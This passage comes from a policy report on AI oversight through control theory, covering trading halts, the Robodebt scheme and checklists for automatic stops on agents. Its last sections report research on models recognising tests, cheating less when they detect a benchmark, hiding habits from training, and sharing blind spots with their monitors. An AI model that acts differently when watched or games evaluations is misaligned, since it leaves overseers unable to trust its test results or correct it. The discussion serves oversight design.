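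Culture is also a doubtful measure of viability, since an arrogant, secretive firm may last for a century. A survey of existing firms leaves out those that have failed, so it can't show that firms fail when they lack one of the functions. The survey scored 212 firms as having no strongly developed function and 141 as having at least one, yet the average age of the firms was 53 years. This hints against Beer's claim, since many firms evidently survive for a long time without any strongly developed function.

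### What AI oversight can learn from this

The evidence supports using the five functions as a checklist, but it doesn't show that a body with all five will succeed. A regulator can ask who performs each function and whether that person has the time and authority to do it. The answers may reveal a gap, such as the lack of a control function in American federal oversight, but not how many staff the regulator needs or how good their decisions will be.

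Chile provides the best evidence for the simplest part of the design, a communications channel that every unit already uses. During the strike, officials used the telex network for a purpose its designers hadn't planned. An AI regulator could set up a direct line to a named officer at each company and use it every week for ordinary business. Staff would then know whom to call about an incident that fits none of the categories in the reporting rules. This evidence comes from a single strike, and an AI company may be much less willing to share bad news than the government-appointed managers of Chile's state-owned factories, who themselves needed reminders.

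The Chilean project also shows why a regulator should test the rule for alerts separately from the flow of data. Figures reached Santiago every day, while the rule that gave managers the first chance to act went unused. A regulator could arrange drills in which a company's staff leave a harmless test fault uncorrected, and record who receives the alert and when. If the alert arrives on time in all 20 drills, the regulator can be 95% confident that the rule fails less than 14% of the time. That is still a high rate for a serious danger, and the regulator would need about 60 drills without a failure to be equally confident that the rate is below 5%.

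A published rule should set the time allowed for each kind of problem, and neither the company nor the regulator should be able to change it alone. A company has a reason to ask for more time, especially before a launch, while a nervous regulator may want every alert immediately. If 30 companies each have 200 faults a month, allowing no time would send the regulator 6,000 alerts a month, and its staff would soon stop reading them carefully.

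A team that wants to keep a problem from head office, or a company that wants to keep one from the regulator, can stop the clock by reporting the problem as fixed when it isn't. The clock should therefore stop only when someone outside the team has checked the repair, which is a job for the audit function.

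## Automating the fastest decisions, with evidence from trading halts and Robodebt

Beer designed his alerts for problems that people have hours to fix. Some failures leave only seconds, so software has to act before anyone reads the alert. Stock exchanges have long faced such failures, and their automatic trading halts are the best-documented case of institutions governing machines that act faster than they do. Australia's Robodebt scheme automated decisions that weren't urgent, and the government demanded money from about 433,000 people without a legal basis.

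### What algorithmic regulation is

Tim O'Reilly, an American publisher of computer books, argued for governing by software in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation* (2013), a chapter of the anthology *Beyond Transparency*. Autopilots, spam filters and the electronics in a car engine all regulate something, and O'Reilly found four features they share:

1. a deep understanding of the desired outcome
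2. measurement in real time of whether the system is achieving it
3. rules that make adjustments as new data arrive
4. a periodic, deeper check of whether the rules themselves are correct.

O'Reilly wanted laws to set goals and limits, and regulators to update the detailed rules as often as programmers update code. Financial markets were one of his main examples, because only other programs can keep track of programs that trade at electronic speed.

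Yeung (2018), in *Algorithmic regulation*, defined the term more exactly, as decision-making systems that manage risk or alter behaviour by continually collecting data from the activity they regulate. Yeung distinguished these systems by three design choices. The standard can be fixed or can adapt to circumstances. Monitoring can react to what has happened or predict what will happen. Enforcement can be automatic, or a person can decide with advice from the software. These choices produce eight kinds of system, and the examples in this table cover four.

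| System | Standard | Monitoring | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt of the whole American stock market after a 7% fall | Fixed | Reactive | Automatic |
| Pause in one share that moves too far from its recent average | Adaptive | Reactive | Automatic |
| Futures exchange's pause before a chain of automatic sales | Fixed | Predictive | Automatic |
| American regulator's software that flags hedge funds with unusually good results | Adaptive | Reactive | Advisory |
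| Robodebt | Fixed | Reactive | Automatic |

Robodebt and the market-wide halt fall into the same category, so these three choices can't explain why Robodebt did so much more harm. Whether people can appeal also matters. Naked Capitalism's critique *Algorithmic Regulation, “Code is Law,” and the Case of Ferguson* (2014) had already asked how people could appeal against a decision if the software was wrong and they weren't allowed to see it. O'Reilly's own list of risks included loss of privacy and the use of data for new purposes. It recommended making the data open to audit but didn't mention appeals.

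### When to leave people out

Automating a decision makes sense if waiting for a person would do more damage than the occasional false alarm. Let p be the chance that an alarm is correct, W the harm done while a correct alarm waits for a person, and F the cost of acting on a false one. Software should act at once if:

p × W > (1 − p) × F

Suppose an AI agent seems to be copying customer records to an outside server at 50 records a minute, and each lost record costs €20. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to respond, the loss from waiting, W, is €15,000. If stopping an innocent agent wastes €500 of work, an automatic stop is worthwhile whenever the probability p that the agent really is copying records is above 3.2%.

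Now suppose a government believes that someone owes it A$2,000 from five years ago. Checking takes a month, which at 5% interest costs about A$8. Collecting a debt that doesn't exist costs the person A$2,000, so automatic collection is worthwhile only if p is above 99.6%. If checking also takes A$100 of an official's time, the threshold falls to 94.6%, which is still hard for a computer match between two databases to meet.

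The formula assumes that the person would decide correctly, but the experiments on human overseers showed that people often don't. It also treats the response as a single act, although a designer can often split it. Software can stop the agent in seconds, and people can then take a day to decide whether to delete its access, restart it or tell the regulator. Rahul Chandel, an engineer who has worked on financial systems, divides the work this way in the discussion under Communications of the ACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*. He says software would handle routine compliance by itself, but when the stakes are high it should only halt and call a person.

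### The crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The CFTC, which regulates futures, and the SEC, which regulates shares, described the crash in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) and in a final report that September. Much of the trading was in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

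| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | The Dow Jones index is down 161 points, or about 1.5%, on worries about Greek debt |
| 2:32 | One investor's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| Just before 2:40 | Two exchanges stop sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca, because of slow replies |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | The E-mini falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses the E-mini for five seconds, after which its price rebounds |
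| 2:45 to 2:55 | Some shares trade at absurd prices, as low as one cent |
| 2:51 | The investor's program finishes selling |
| Close | The Dow, which was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest, ends 348 points down |

The selling program was itself a badly designed regulator. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it placed orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Setting the pace this way assumes that high volume means many buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, were passing the same contracts among themselves. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

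Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Suppose each contract it sold changed hands k times in the next minute. Those trades would add k contracts to the volume and cause another 0.09k sales a minute later. If k is above about 11, each round of selling is larger than the last even if no new investor arrives. This positive feedback arose because the program measured volume when the seller needed to know how many people wanted to buy. Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes the final report's warning that high volume isn't a reliable sign of liquidity, the ease of finding someone to trade with.

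The five-second pause interrupted the chain of sales in the futures market. The exchange's software checked waiting orders that would become sales if the price fell further, and it paused trading when those sales would have moved the price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. The pause was shorter than one step by the AI agents in earlier examples, but long enough for buyers to return. The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the rebound that followed, though a single case doesn't prove it.

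The pause didn't cover shares, and some of the worst prices came after it. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in volatile shares. Some people told the regulators that this made matters worse because orders went to other exchanges that hadn't slowed down. Others thought the slowdown had attracted buyers, and the preliminary report did not settle the question. CME Group (2010), which ran the futures exchange, concluded that all the linked markets needed uniform limits.

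The United States also had a market-wide halt at the time, but the crash didn't trigger it because the Dow fell by less than the required 10%. The crash also came after 2:30 p.m., when a 10% fall no longer triggered the halt.

Exchanges later cancelled trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. An investor who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price had no trade cancelled. A fixed threshold like this is harsh on people who just miss it, but it let exchanges correct thousands of trades without judging each one.

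### The halts that followed

Regulators acted before they understood the crash. By June 2010 exchanges were testing five-minute pauses for individual shares, and in 2013 a system called limit up–limit down replaced them. The table compares limit up–limit down with other halts, including the futures exchange's current overnight rule, as described in CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Halt | Trigger | Length |
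|---|---|---|
| Limit up–limit down, large American companies | Price stays for 15 seconds at a limit normally 5% from its five-minute average | 5 minutes |
| American market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7%, then 13%, from the previous close | 15 minutes each |
| American market-wide halt, last stage | S&P 500 falls 20% | Rest of the day |
| E-mini overnight | Price moves more than 3.5% within an hour | 2 minutes |
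| China, January 2016 | CSI 300 index moves 5% | 15 minutes |
| China, January 2016, last stage | CSI 300 index moves 7% | Rest of the day |

A share that has averaged $50 over the last five minutes can trade between $47.50 and $52.50. The limits move with the average, so a reasonable change in price over a whole morning doesn't cause a pause. But a steady slide may not cause one either. If a share loses 1% a minute, its price stays only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, but after half an hour it has lost 26%. An AI monitor that compares an agent's behaviour with its own recent average can miss gradual change in the same way, so it needs a second, fixed limit.

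The new system had its first severe test on August 24, 2015. American shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China, and SEC staff counted 1,278 five-minute halts in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper. With many shares and funds halted, they couldn't tell what the baskets were worth, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Each halt followed its rule, but together the halts removed information that traders elsewhere in the market needed.

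The market-wide halts worked better in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes and then resumed in an orderly way. The index never reached the next threshold, 13%, although it closed 12% down on March 16. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended. However, the group was partly judging its own members' rule, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

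China's trading-halt rule lasted four trading days. On January 4, 2016, its first day in force, the index fell 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. About six minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7% and the market closed for the day. On January 7, the market closed about two minutes after trading resumed from the first halt, so investors had about 15 minutes of trading all day. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

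### Whether a nearby limit speeds up selling

China's experience looks like a magnet effect, in which people hurry to sell because they expect a limit to lock them in. After the first halt in China, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. The first two stages in the American rules are six points apart. But investors were also worried about China's economy and currency that week, and a temporary ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end, so some of the selling would have happened under any rule.

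Studies disagree about how common the magnet effect is. Most of them concern daily price limits on single shares, which stop the price from moving further but don't stop trading. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes a study of 345 Taiwanese shares whose prices accelerated towards the upper limit, with only weak evidence of the same towards the lower one. Researchers also found a magnet effect in Korea, while a study of American bond futures found that prices tended to turn back. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) tested every trade between the opening and the moment a share hit its limit. A magnet effect should make further moves towards the limit more likely as the limit gets closer, but the study found that they became less likely. *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules*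 (2017) lists earlier results on both sides and calls the question controversial.

Simulation hasn't settled the question. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that price limits and trading halts prevented falls about equally well when they used the same price range and time range. But price limits caused unfilled sell orders to pile up just above the lowest permitted price. The simulated falls came from mistaken orders in a single share, and the paper warns that a halt on a whole index may cause a rush to sell as the index nears the level that triggers it.

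A designer can control the spacing of the stages more easily than how nervous people get. A mild first stage does little good if the drastic second stage is so close that everyone has a reason to act before it.

### Twelve years to see who was trading

Triggering a fast stop takes little information, but working out whether its threshold is right takes a great deal. In May 2010 the regulators had no single record of who had placed which order. According to the preliminary report, trading took microseconds, while data collection was neither standardised nor fully automated. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that SEC staff went through data on more than 19 billion shares for a first report that took nearly two weeks and explained little. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates the final report to September 30, 147 days after a crash that lasted about half an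 hour.

The SEC responded with the consolidated audit trail, one database of every order and trade in American shares and options. It proposed the database in the month of the crash and adopted the rule in July 2012. The exchanges then had to agree on a plan, which the SEC approved in November 2016. They replaced the first contractor in 2019 after missed deadlines. Brokers began to report in June 2020, and customer information, the last major part, became due in May 2024, almost 12 years after the rule and 14 after the crash.

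During those years the regulators introduced limit up–limit down, changed the market-wide thresholds and dealt with the market turmoil of August 2015, all without the full record. Acting without it was reasonable, because a rough threshold that somebody later corrects is better than none. But the 12-year delay is a warning for AI oversight, where companies' logs don't yet follow a common format. If a new model came out every 59 days, as in the earlier examples, about 74 models would be released in the time it took to build a similar database.

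### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia pays benefits by the fortnight and reduces them when recipients earn more than a set amount per fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services checked these payments against yearly earnings that employers had reported to the tax office. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, the department told recipients to explain any difference online. If a recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or only confirmed the yearly total, software divided that total equally among the fortnights and calculated a debt.

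A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then study for the other half on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 in a fortnight. The student earns nothing while on the benefit, so owes nothing. But the software spreads the A$26,000 in earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculates that each payment should have been A$400 lower. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a false debt of A$5,200, to which the scheme could add a 10% penalty.

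In Kalman's terms, the student's fortnightly income was unobservable. It could not be calculated from the yearly total, because someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight would have had the same total. An expert report for the Commission, described in The Conversation, found that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time work, especially students.

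Before Robodebt, the department used the same mismatches only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chose those most likely to contain an overpayment, and asked employers for details where necessary. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. Enforcement had changed from advisory to automatic and grown about fifty-fold, but the measurement was still as poor.

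Many of the debts arose because people didn't reply. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Many notices went to old addresses, and the department had left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. People who didn't reply might have agreed, moved house or been unable to find a payslip from five years earlier, but the software treated them all the same way.

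The sums differ slightly between official accounts. The Commission counted A$746 million in refunds to about 381,000 people and A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts. In the Federal Court's latest judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) says the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each, and recovered about A$751 million. A first settlement paid A$112 million, and the court has now approved up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

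### Five years of warnings

| Date | Warning or decision |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging may not fit the law |
| February 2015 | Ministers read that the plan would need a change in the law |
| March 2015 | The proposal for Cabinet states that no change is necessary and doesn't mention averaging |
| December 2016 | Newspapers report wrong debts, and the main welfare association writes to the minister |
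| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, finds technical faults but accepts the calculation |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice says that averaging isn't permissible, and nobody finalises it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers give the same advice in a court case |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General confirms it |
| November 19, 2019 | The government stops raising debts on averaging alone |

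Complaints gave Robodebt's feedback loop a sensor of sorts, and it was fairly quick. Serious complaints were public within three months of the full launch, but the correction took another 35 months. Collecting complaints faster could therefore have cut the 38-month delay by at most three months.

The scheme lacked O'Reilly's fourth feature, a link from evidence of error to the rule that caused it. The tribunal that hears appeals against benefit decisions set aside a number of debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases, didn't appeal and kept using the rule. The tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished, so other recipients couldn't cite them. The repeated error looked like a series of separate disputes, a risk already identified in the study of the Dutch welfare program Avola.

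Several bodies could have supplied the missing feedback link. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the Commissioner's dismay that the Ombudsman, the information commissioner, the office coordinating government legal services and the tribunal did nothing effective to hinder the scheme. None of them controlled the rule. The Commission also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of legal authority, so the failure went beyond poor design. A feedback link is weak if the people who receive the bad news can hide it, and change came only after court cases that the department couldn't settle quietly.

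### Comparing the two

| | Trading halt | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversibility** | Trading resumes by itself within minutes or the next day | Refunds came years later, and nothing can undo the distress and deaths |
| **Measured quantity** | A price that everyone can see | Fortnightly income, guessed from a yearly total |
| **Cost of a false alarm** | A short wait, shared among traders | About A$4,070 claimed from one person, often on a low income |
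| **Appeal** | Rarely necessary, because the halt expires | Recipients had to disprove the debt, then apply to a tribunal |

Robodebt does worse on every row, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. Two further calculations suggest that better data would have removed most of the false debts, and that far fewer people would have paid money they didn't owe if the software had still guessed incomes but each debt had expired unless an official confirmed it. A short or self-cancelling action can therefore partly make up for a poor sensor, though people would still have received frightening letters.

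Regulators corrected faulty trading halts quickly because the failures were public and cost influential people money. China dropped its rule after four days. Robodebt's errors fell on people who had few ways to make themselves heard and whom ministers had described as a burden on taxpayers. An AI company will notice within hours if an automatic stop interrupts its largest customer, but it may take much longer to notice one that wrongly cuts off people applying for benefits through a public service.

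### A checklist for automatic stops on AI agents

The following tests apply to any rule that lets software stop an agent without asking a person.

1. **Urgency.** Would waiting for a person cost more than the expected false alarms? If not, let the software advise.
2. **Measurement.** Does the trigger use something a sensor records directly, such as a payment or the use of a password? A score that guesses the agent's intentions should lead only to mild and brief stops.
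3. **A safe state.** Can staff restart the agent where it left off? Stopping halfway through a database update may do more damage than letting it finish.
4. **Coverage.** Does the stop also apply to other agents and services that could continue the same task, as the linked exchanges did in 2010?
5. **Dependence.** What other systems need this agent's output, and what will they do without it?
6. **Spacing.** Is there enough room between a mild stop and a drastic one for people to act?
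7. **Silence.** What happens if nobody responds? A stop for excessive spending can expire after ten minutes, but one for suspected theft of a model's weights should last until a person lifts it.
8. **Appeal.** Can the people affected reach somebody with the power to reverse the stop, and within what time?
9. **Correction.** Who counts the false alarms and missed incidents, and can that person suspend the rule?

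The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) support the last two. The commission asked for a clear path to review, a plain explanation of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and better ways for front-line staff to report problems. Publishing every detail of a security trigger would help an attacker, so an AI company might show some thresholds only to its regulator.

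A company can estimate whether an automatic stop is practical before switching it on. Suppose it runs 1,000 agents day and night and each takes a step every ten seconds, for 8.64 million steps a day. A trigger that wrongly fires once in 100,000 steps causes about 86 false stops a day. If it also catches five real incidents, only 5.5% of its alarms are correct. That can be enough, since an automatic stop was worthwhile above 3.2% in the example of the copied records. If each review takes ten minutes, staff would need about 15 hours a day to review the 91 stops, so the company should budget for at least two reviewers before it switches the trigger on.

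### AI as a tool for regulators

An oversight body that must follow millions of steps a day will need software to read them, and companies such as OpenAI already run automated monitors on their own agents. A regulator could use similar tools to search incident reports, compare companies' safety claims or test a model with thousands of dangerous requests. Most of these uses are advisory. The tool flags a case and a person decides, so a mistake wastes some staff time, provided the person really checks.

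Faster detection doesn't speed up the rest of the loop. After two large frauds, the SEC began to use software that flags hedge funds that greatly outperform others with the same stated strategy. O'Reilly noted that a flagged fund still faced a long process of investigation and negotiation, one case at a time. If a regulator can investigate only 40 cases a year and an AI tool raises the number of flags from 50 a year to 500, the backlog grows by 460 cases a year instead of 10. The regulator then needs a way to rank the flags, or a mild response it can apply to many of them at once.

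Chandel proposes a still faster approach, which is to build the rules into AI systems so that the systems themselves detect and correct violations before harm spreads. A reader objected that this is like letting companies write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied that people would write the rules and the software would only carry them out. That answers part of the objection, but someone outside still has to check that the software applies the rules as written. In Robodebt, people wrote the rule and the software applied it as written, but the department itself judged whether the rule was lawful.

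The earlier example of two AI monitors that each miss 10% of incidents covered only the extremes, in which their misses were independent or identical. Real monitors will probably fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, the share that both miss is:

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

| Correlation | Both miss | Missed out of 1,000 incidents |
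|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

Even a moderate correlation between two monitors' misses removes much of the benefit of the second monitor. A regulator can measure this correlation by planting 200 known incidents and counting how many both monitors miss. If each monitor misses 20 and the misses are independent, both should miss about two of the same incidents. If both miss the same 11, the correlation is about 0.5.

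Faults that a monitor shares with the agent it checks are harder to find. Suppose both come from the same base model and treat a certain kind of invalid permission as valid. When the agent acts on such a permission, the monitor does not flag it. If this error causes 40% of real incidents, and the monitor catches 95% of the others, it catches 57% overall. It could still score 95% on tests invented by staff, because people tend to invent incidents that look wrong to them. Some test cases should therefore come from real failures that outsiders, customers or network records revealed.

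An overseer can rely on the same information as the body it oversees, as well as the same model. When the Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, the department responsible for the law first gave him a new legal opinion supporting averaging, but did not include the 2014 advice against it. When he asked for earlier advice, the department supplied it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. Staff of the department that ran the scheme also had considerable input into his report. Ministers then cited the report for two years as proof that the scheme was lawful. An AI regulator is in a similar position if it runs its own model on logs selected by the company, even if that model is very different from the company's.

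The regulator can reduce both kinds of dependence by using a model from another developer, collecting some records directly from the services that agents use, and keeping a few simple rules that involve no AI. A rule that blocks any payment above €10,000 without a second signature will miss most kinds of misconduct, but it can't repeat an agent's misreading of a permission, and anyone can check whether it worked.

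## Allowing for companies and models that adapt to being watched

The most serious objection to designing AI oversight with control theory is that companies and some AI models can adapt to being watched. Control theory usually assumes that the governed system, such as a room with a thermostat, doesn't reason about its regulator. But companies have lawyers who read the rules, and some AI models consider whether somebody is testing them. A company or an AI agent that knows about a €10,000 limit on payments can avoid it by splitting a €12,000 payment into two of €6,000. If companies or models can work out what the regulator measures and change only that, even a control loop with good sensors and short delays will keep the wrong thing within limits.

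### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The Bank of England had seen a fairly steady relationship between the amount of money in the economy and other economic figures, but the relationship became unreliable when the Bank tried to use it to guide policy. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

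In a recent example, Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK AI Security Institute examined cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. A high score normally indicates skill, but an unskilled model can get one by cheating. The law contradicts the assumption that a sensor's reading keeps the same relationship to the essential variable after people start acting on it.

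The American psychologist Donald Campbell added that relying on an indicator can damage the activity it measures. If a school depends on its test results, its teachers may stop teaching whatever isn't tested, so the pupils' education gets worse while their scores rise. If a regulator ranks AI companies by how many incidents they report, managers have a reason to look less hard for them, and will then correct fewer. Campbell's law contradicts the assumption that measuring a system doesn't change it.

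The Lucas critique, published by the American economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that equations fitted to people's behaviour under one policy can mislead anyone planning another. Figures from the 1960s suggested that a country could have lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. When governments tried this, people came to expect the inflation and the gain in jobs didn't last.

Suppose 40 of last year's new AI models used more than a certain amount of computing power, and a regulator decides to evaluate every model above that threshold, expecting 40 evaluations. The developers of 25 of those models trim them to just below the threshold, so the regulator evaluates only 15, although the other 25 are almost as capable as before. The rates in the earlier two-state model of a company's risk could likewise shift as soon as the regulator changed its rules.

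A regulator's prediction can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it, even when nobody is evading anything. Kolt and colleagues call this performative prediction and give the example of software that estimates house prices. Its estimates influence what buyers pay, which in turn affects its later estimates. If a regulator rates a company as low-risk and inspects it less often, it will find fewer faults there, and the rating will seem correct.

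### Cars that recognised a test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised official emissions tests. The cars limited their pollution during a test, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

More frequent official tests would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the rigged cars gave the same readings as clean ones. The deception began to come to light when researchers put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to act differently in tests without anyone intending it.

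### What models do when they recognise a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

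Li and colleagues asked the models directly, which shows whether they can detect a test but not how often they think about it unprompted. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its reasoning, which is already becoming a less reliable guide, isn't enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguish internally between tests and real use. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic translated a model's internal states into text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

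This matters because models may behave differently when they think they are being watched. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports what it calls very tentative results from a quick experiment in which a task tempted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated 34% of the time, but 7% of the time when an added sentence said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

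*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially one way, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them substantially the other way. This may be compatible with the Fable result, since the sentence in that experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

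Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it takes a task for real and 7% when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The regulator will measure a cheating rate of 12.4%. Running 1,000 tests would give a confidence range of about 10% to 14%, still far below the 34% that users will encounter. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to about 8%, and the model will look safer although its behaviour in real use is the same. The error can also go the other way, as in the OpenAI study, where the models looked worse in tests than they were. Adding a safety margin therefore won't solve the problem while the direction of the error is unknown.

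Developers seldom publish the information needed to correct the figure. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

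Some evaluators have become more cautious about the assessments they give. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done well partly because it knew it was being tested (Fortune, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment for this reason. Li and colleagues suggest publishing each test's results with a score for how recognisable the test is, which would at least warn readers.

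Models can recognise the auditor as well as the test. Many coding tools show the model the user's email address. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that frontier models can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, and report less confidence in their own behaviour, when they think the user is a known AI researcher. The effects were small on average, but auditors would still be wise to use ordinary customer accounts.

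Correction may be the next part of the feedback loop to weaken. OpenAI describes an internal model that, during training, sometimes considered how its actions might shape later models and avoided behaviour that training could reinforce. That could be harmless or even helpful. But if a model hides a bad habit because it expects training to remove the habit, its trainers won't see the behaviour they need to correct.

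### Audit methods that age quickly

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to verify a slowdown in development. The plan relies on methods that may not last. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko points out that no standard exists for a rigorous audit, and that systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer ones don't, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research lab Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't know how to solve this.

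Findings about models can go out of date even faster than methods do. For example, peralice wrote that models often keep cheating when they're obviously being tested, then four days later found an exception in Fable 5.2.

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses dangers that arise while a company is using the model internally, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but any oversight body that sees only public models does have this gap.

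An oversight body can plan for its tests to age. Suppose a test stays useful for six months before models learn to recognise it, and a replacement takes nine months to develop. If the staff start on the replacement when the old test fails, they have a working test only 40% of the time. If they start each new test as soon as they finish the last one, they have one 67% of the time. Two teams whose schedules are four and a half months apart could keep at least one test working at all times, but specialists for a second team are hard to find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand.

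### Inspections without warning

If a company needs two weeks to tidy up and the regulator gives a month's notice, the regulator will only see the company after it has tidied up. Random, unannounced visits prevent this. The EU AI Office is poorly placed to make such visits because its requests for access to a model include a deadline, which gives the company notice.

A random sample of a model's real work is the equivalent of an unannounced visit. Chiodo recommends sampling a model when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes using real conversations to complement written tests, which a model may recognise. Evidence from ordinary use doesn't depend on whether a model can spot a test. Steinhardt objects that such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Reading customers' conversations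 also raises privacy questions.

Data from real use is therefore most valuable as a check on the tests. A regulator could measure the same behaviour in tests and in real use, and set a limit on the difference, as it would for any other essential variable. OpenAI has begun to track this difference for its own models.

### Several measures at once

Fooling three different sensors is harder than fooling one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to make the model misbehave. The Fable experiment shows the benefit on a small scale. The model's account of its work looked so honest that peralice first suspected the graders were wrong. Comparing the account with the code showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions.

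The protection disappears if the developer keeps training a model until every measure looks good, because Goodhart's law then applies to all of them. At least one measure should stay out of training, staff bonuses and advertising, and preferably only the regulator should know its details. Even then, a company that sees its scores on that measure often enough can work out what raises them.

### Robust and adaptive control

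Control engineers have long dealt with systems they don't fully know. A robust controller works for every system within a stated range. Suppose the gap between AI's abilities and its safeguards doubles every two to four months, but nobody knows the exact figure. With a delay of one month, a regulator can use any correction rate from 17% to 146% a month if the doubling time is four months, and from 35% to 136% if it is two, so a rate of 60% works in both cases. With a delay of three months, no rate works for a two-month doubling, so the regulator has to shorten the delay.

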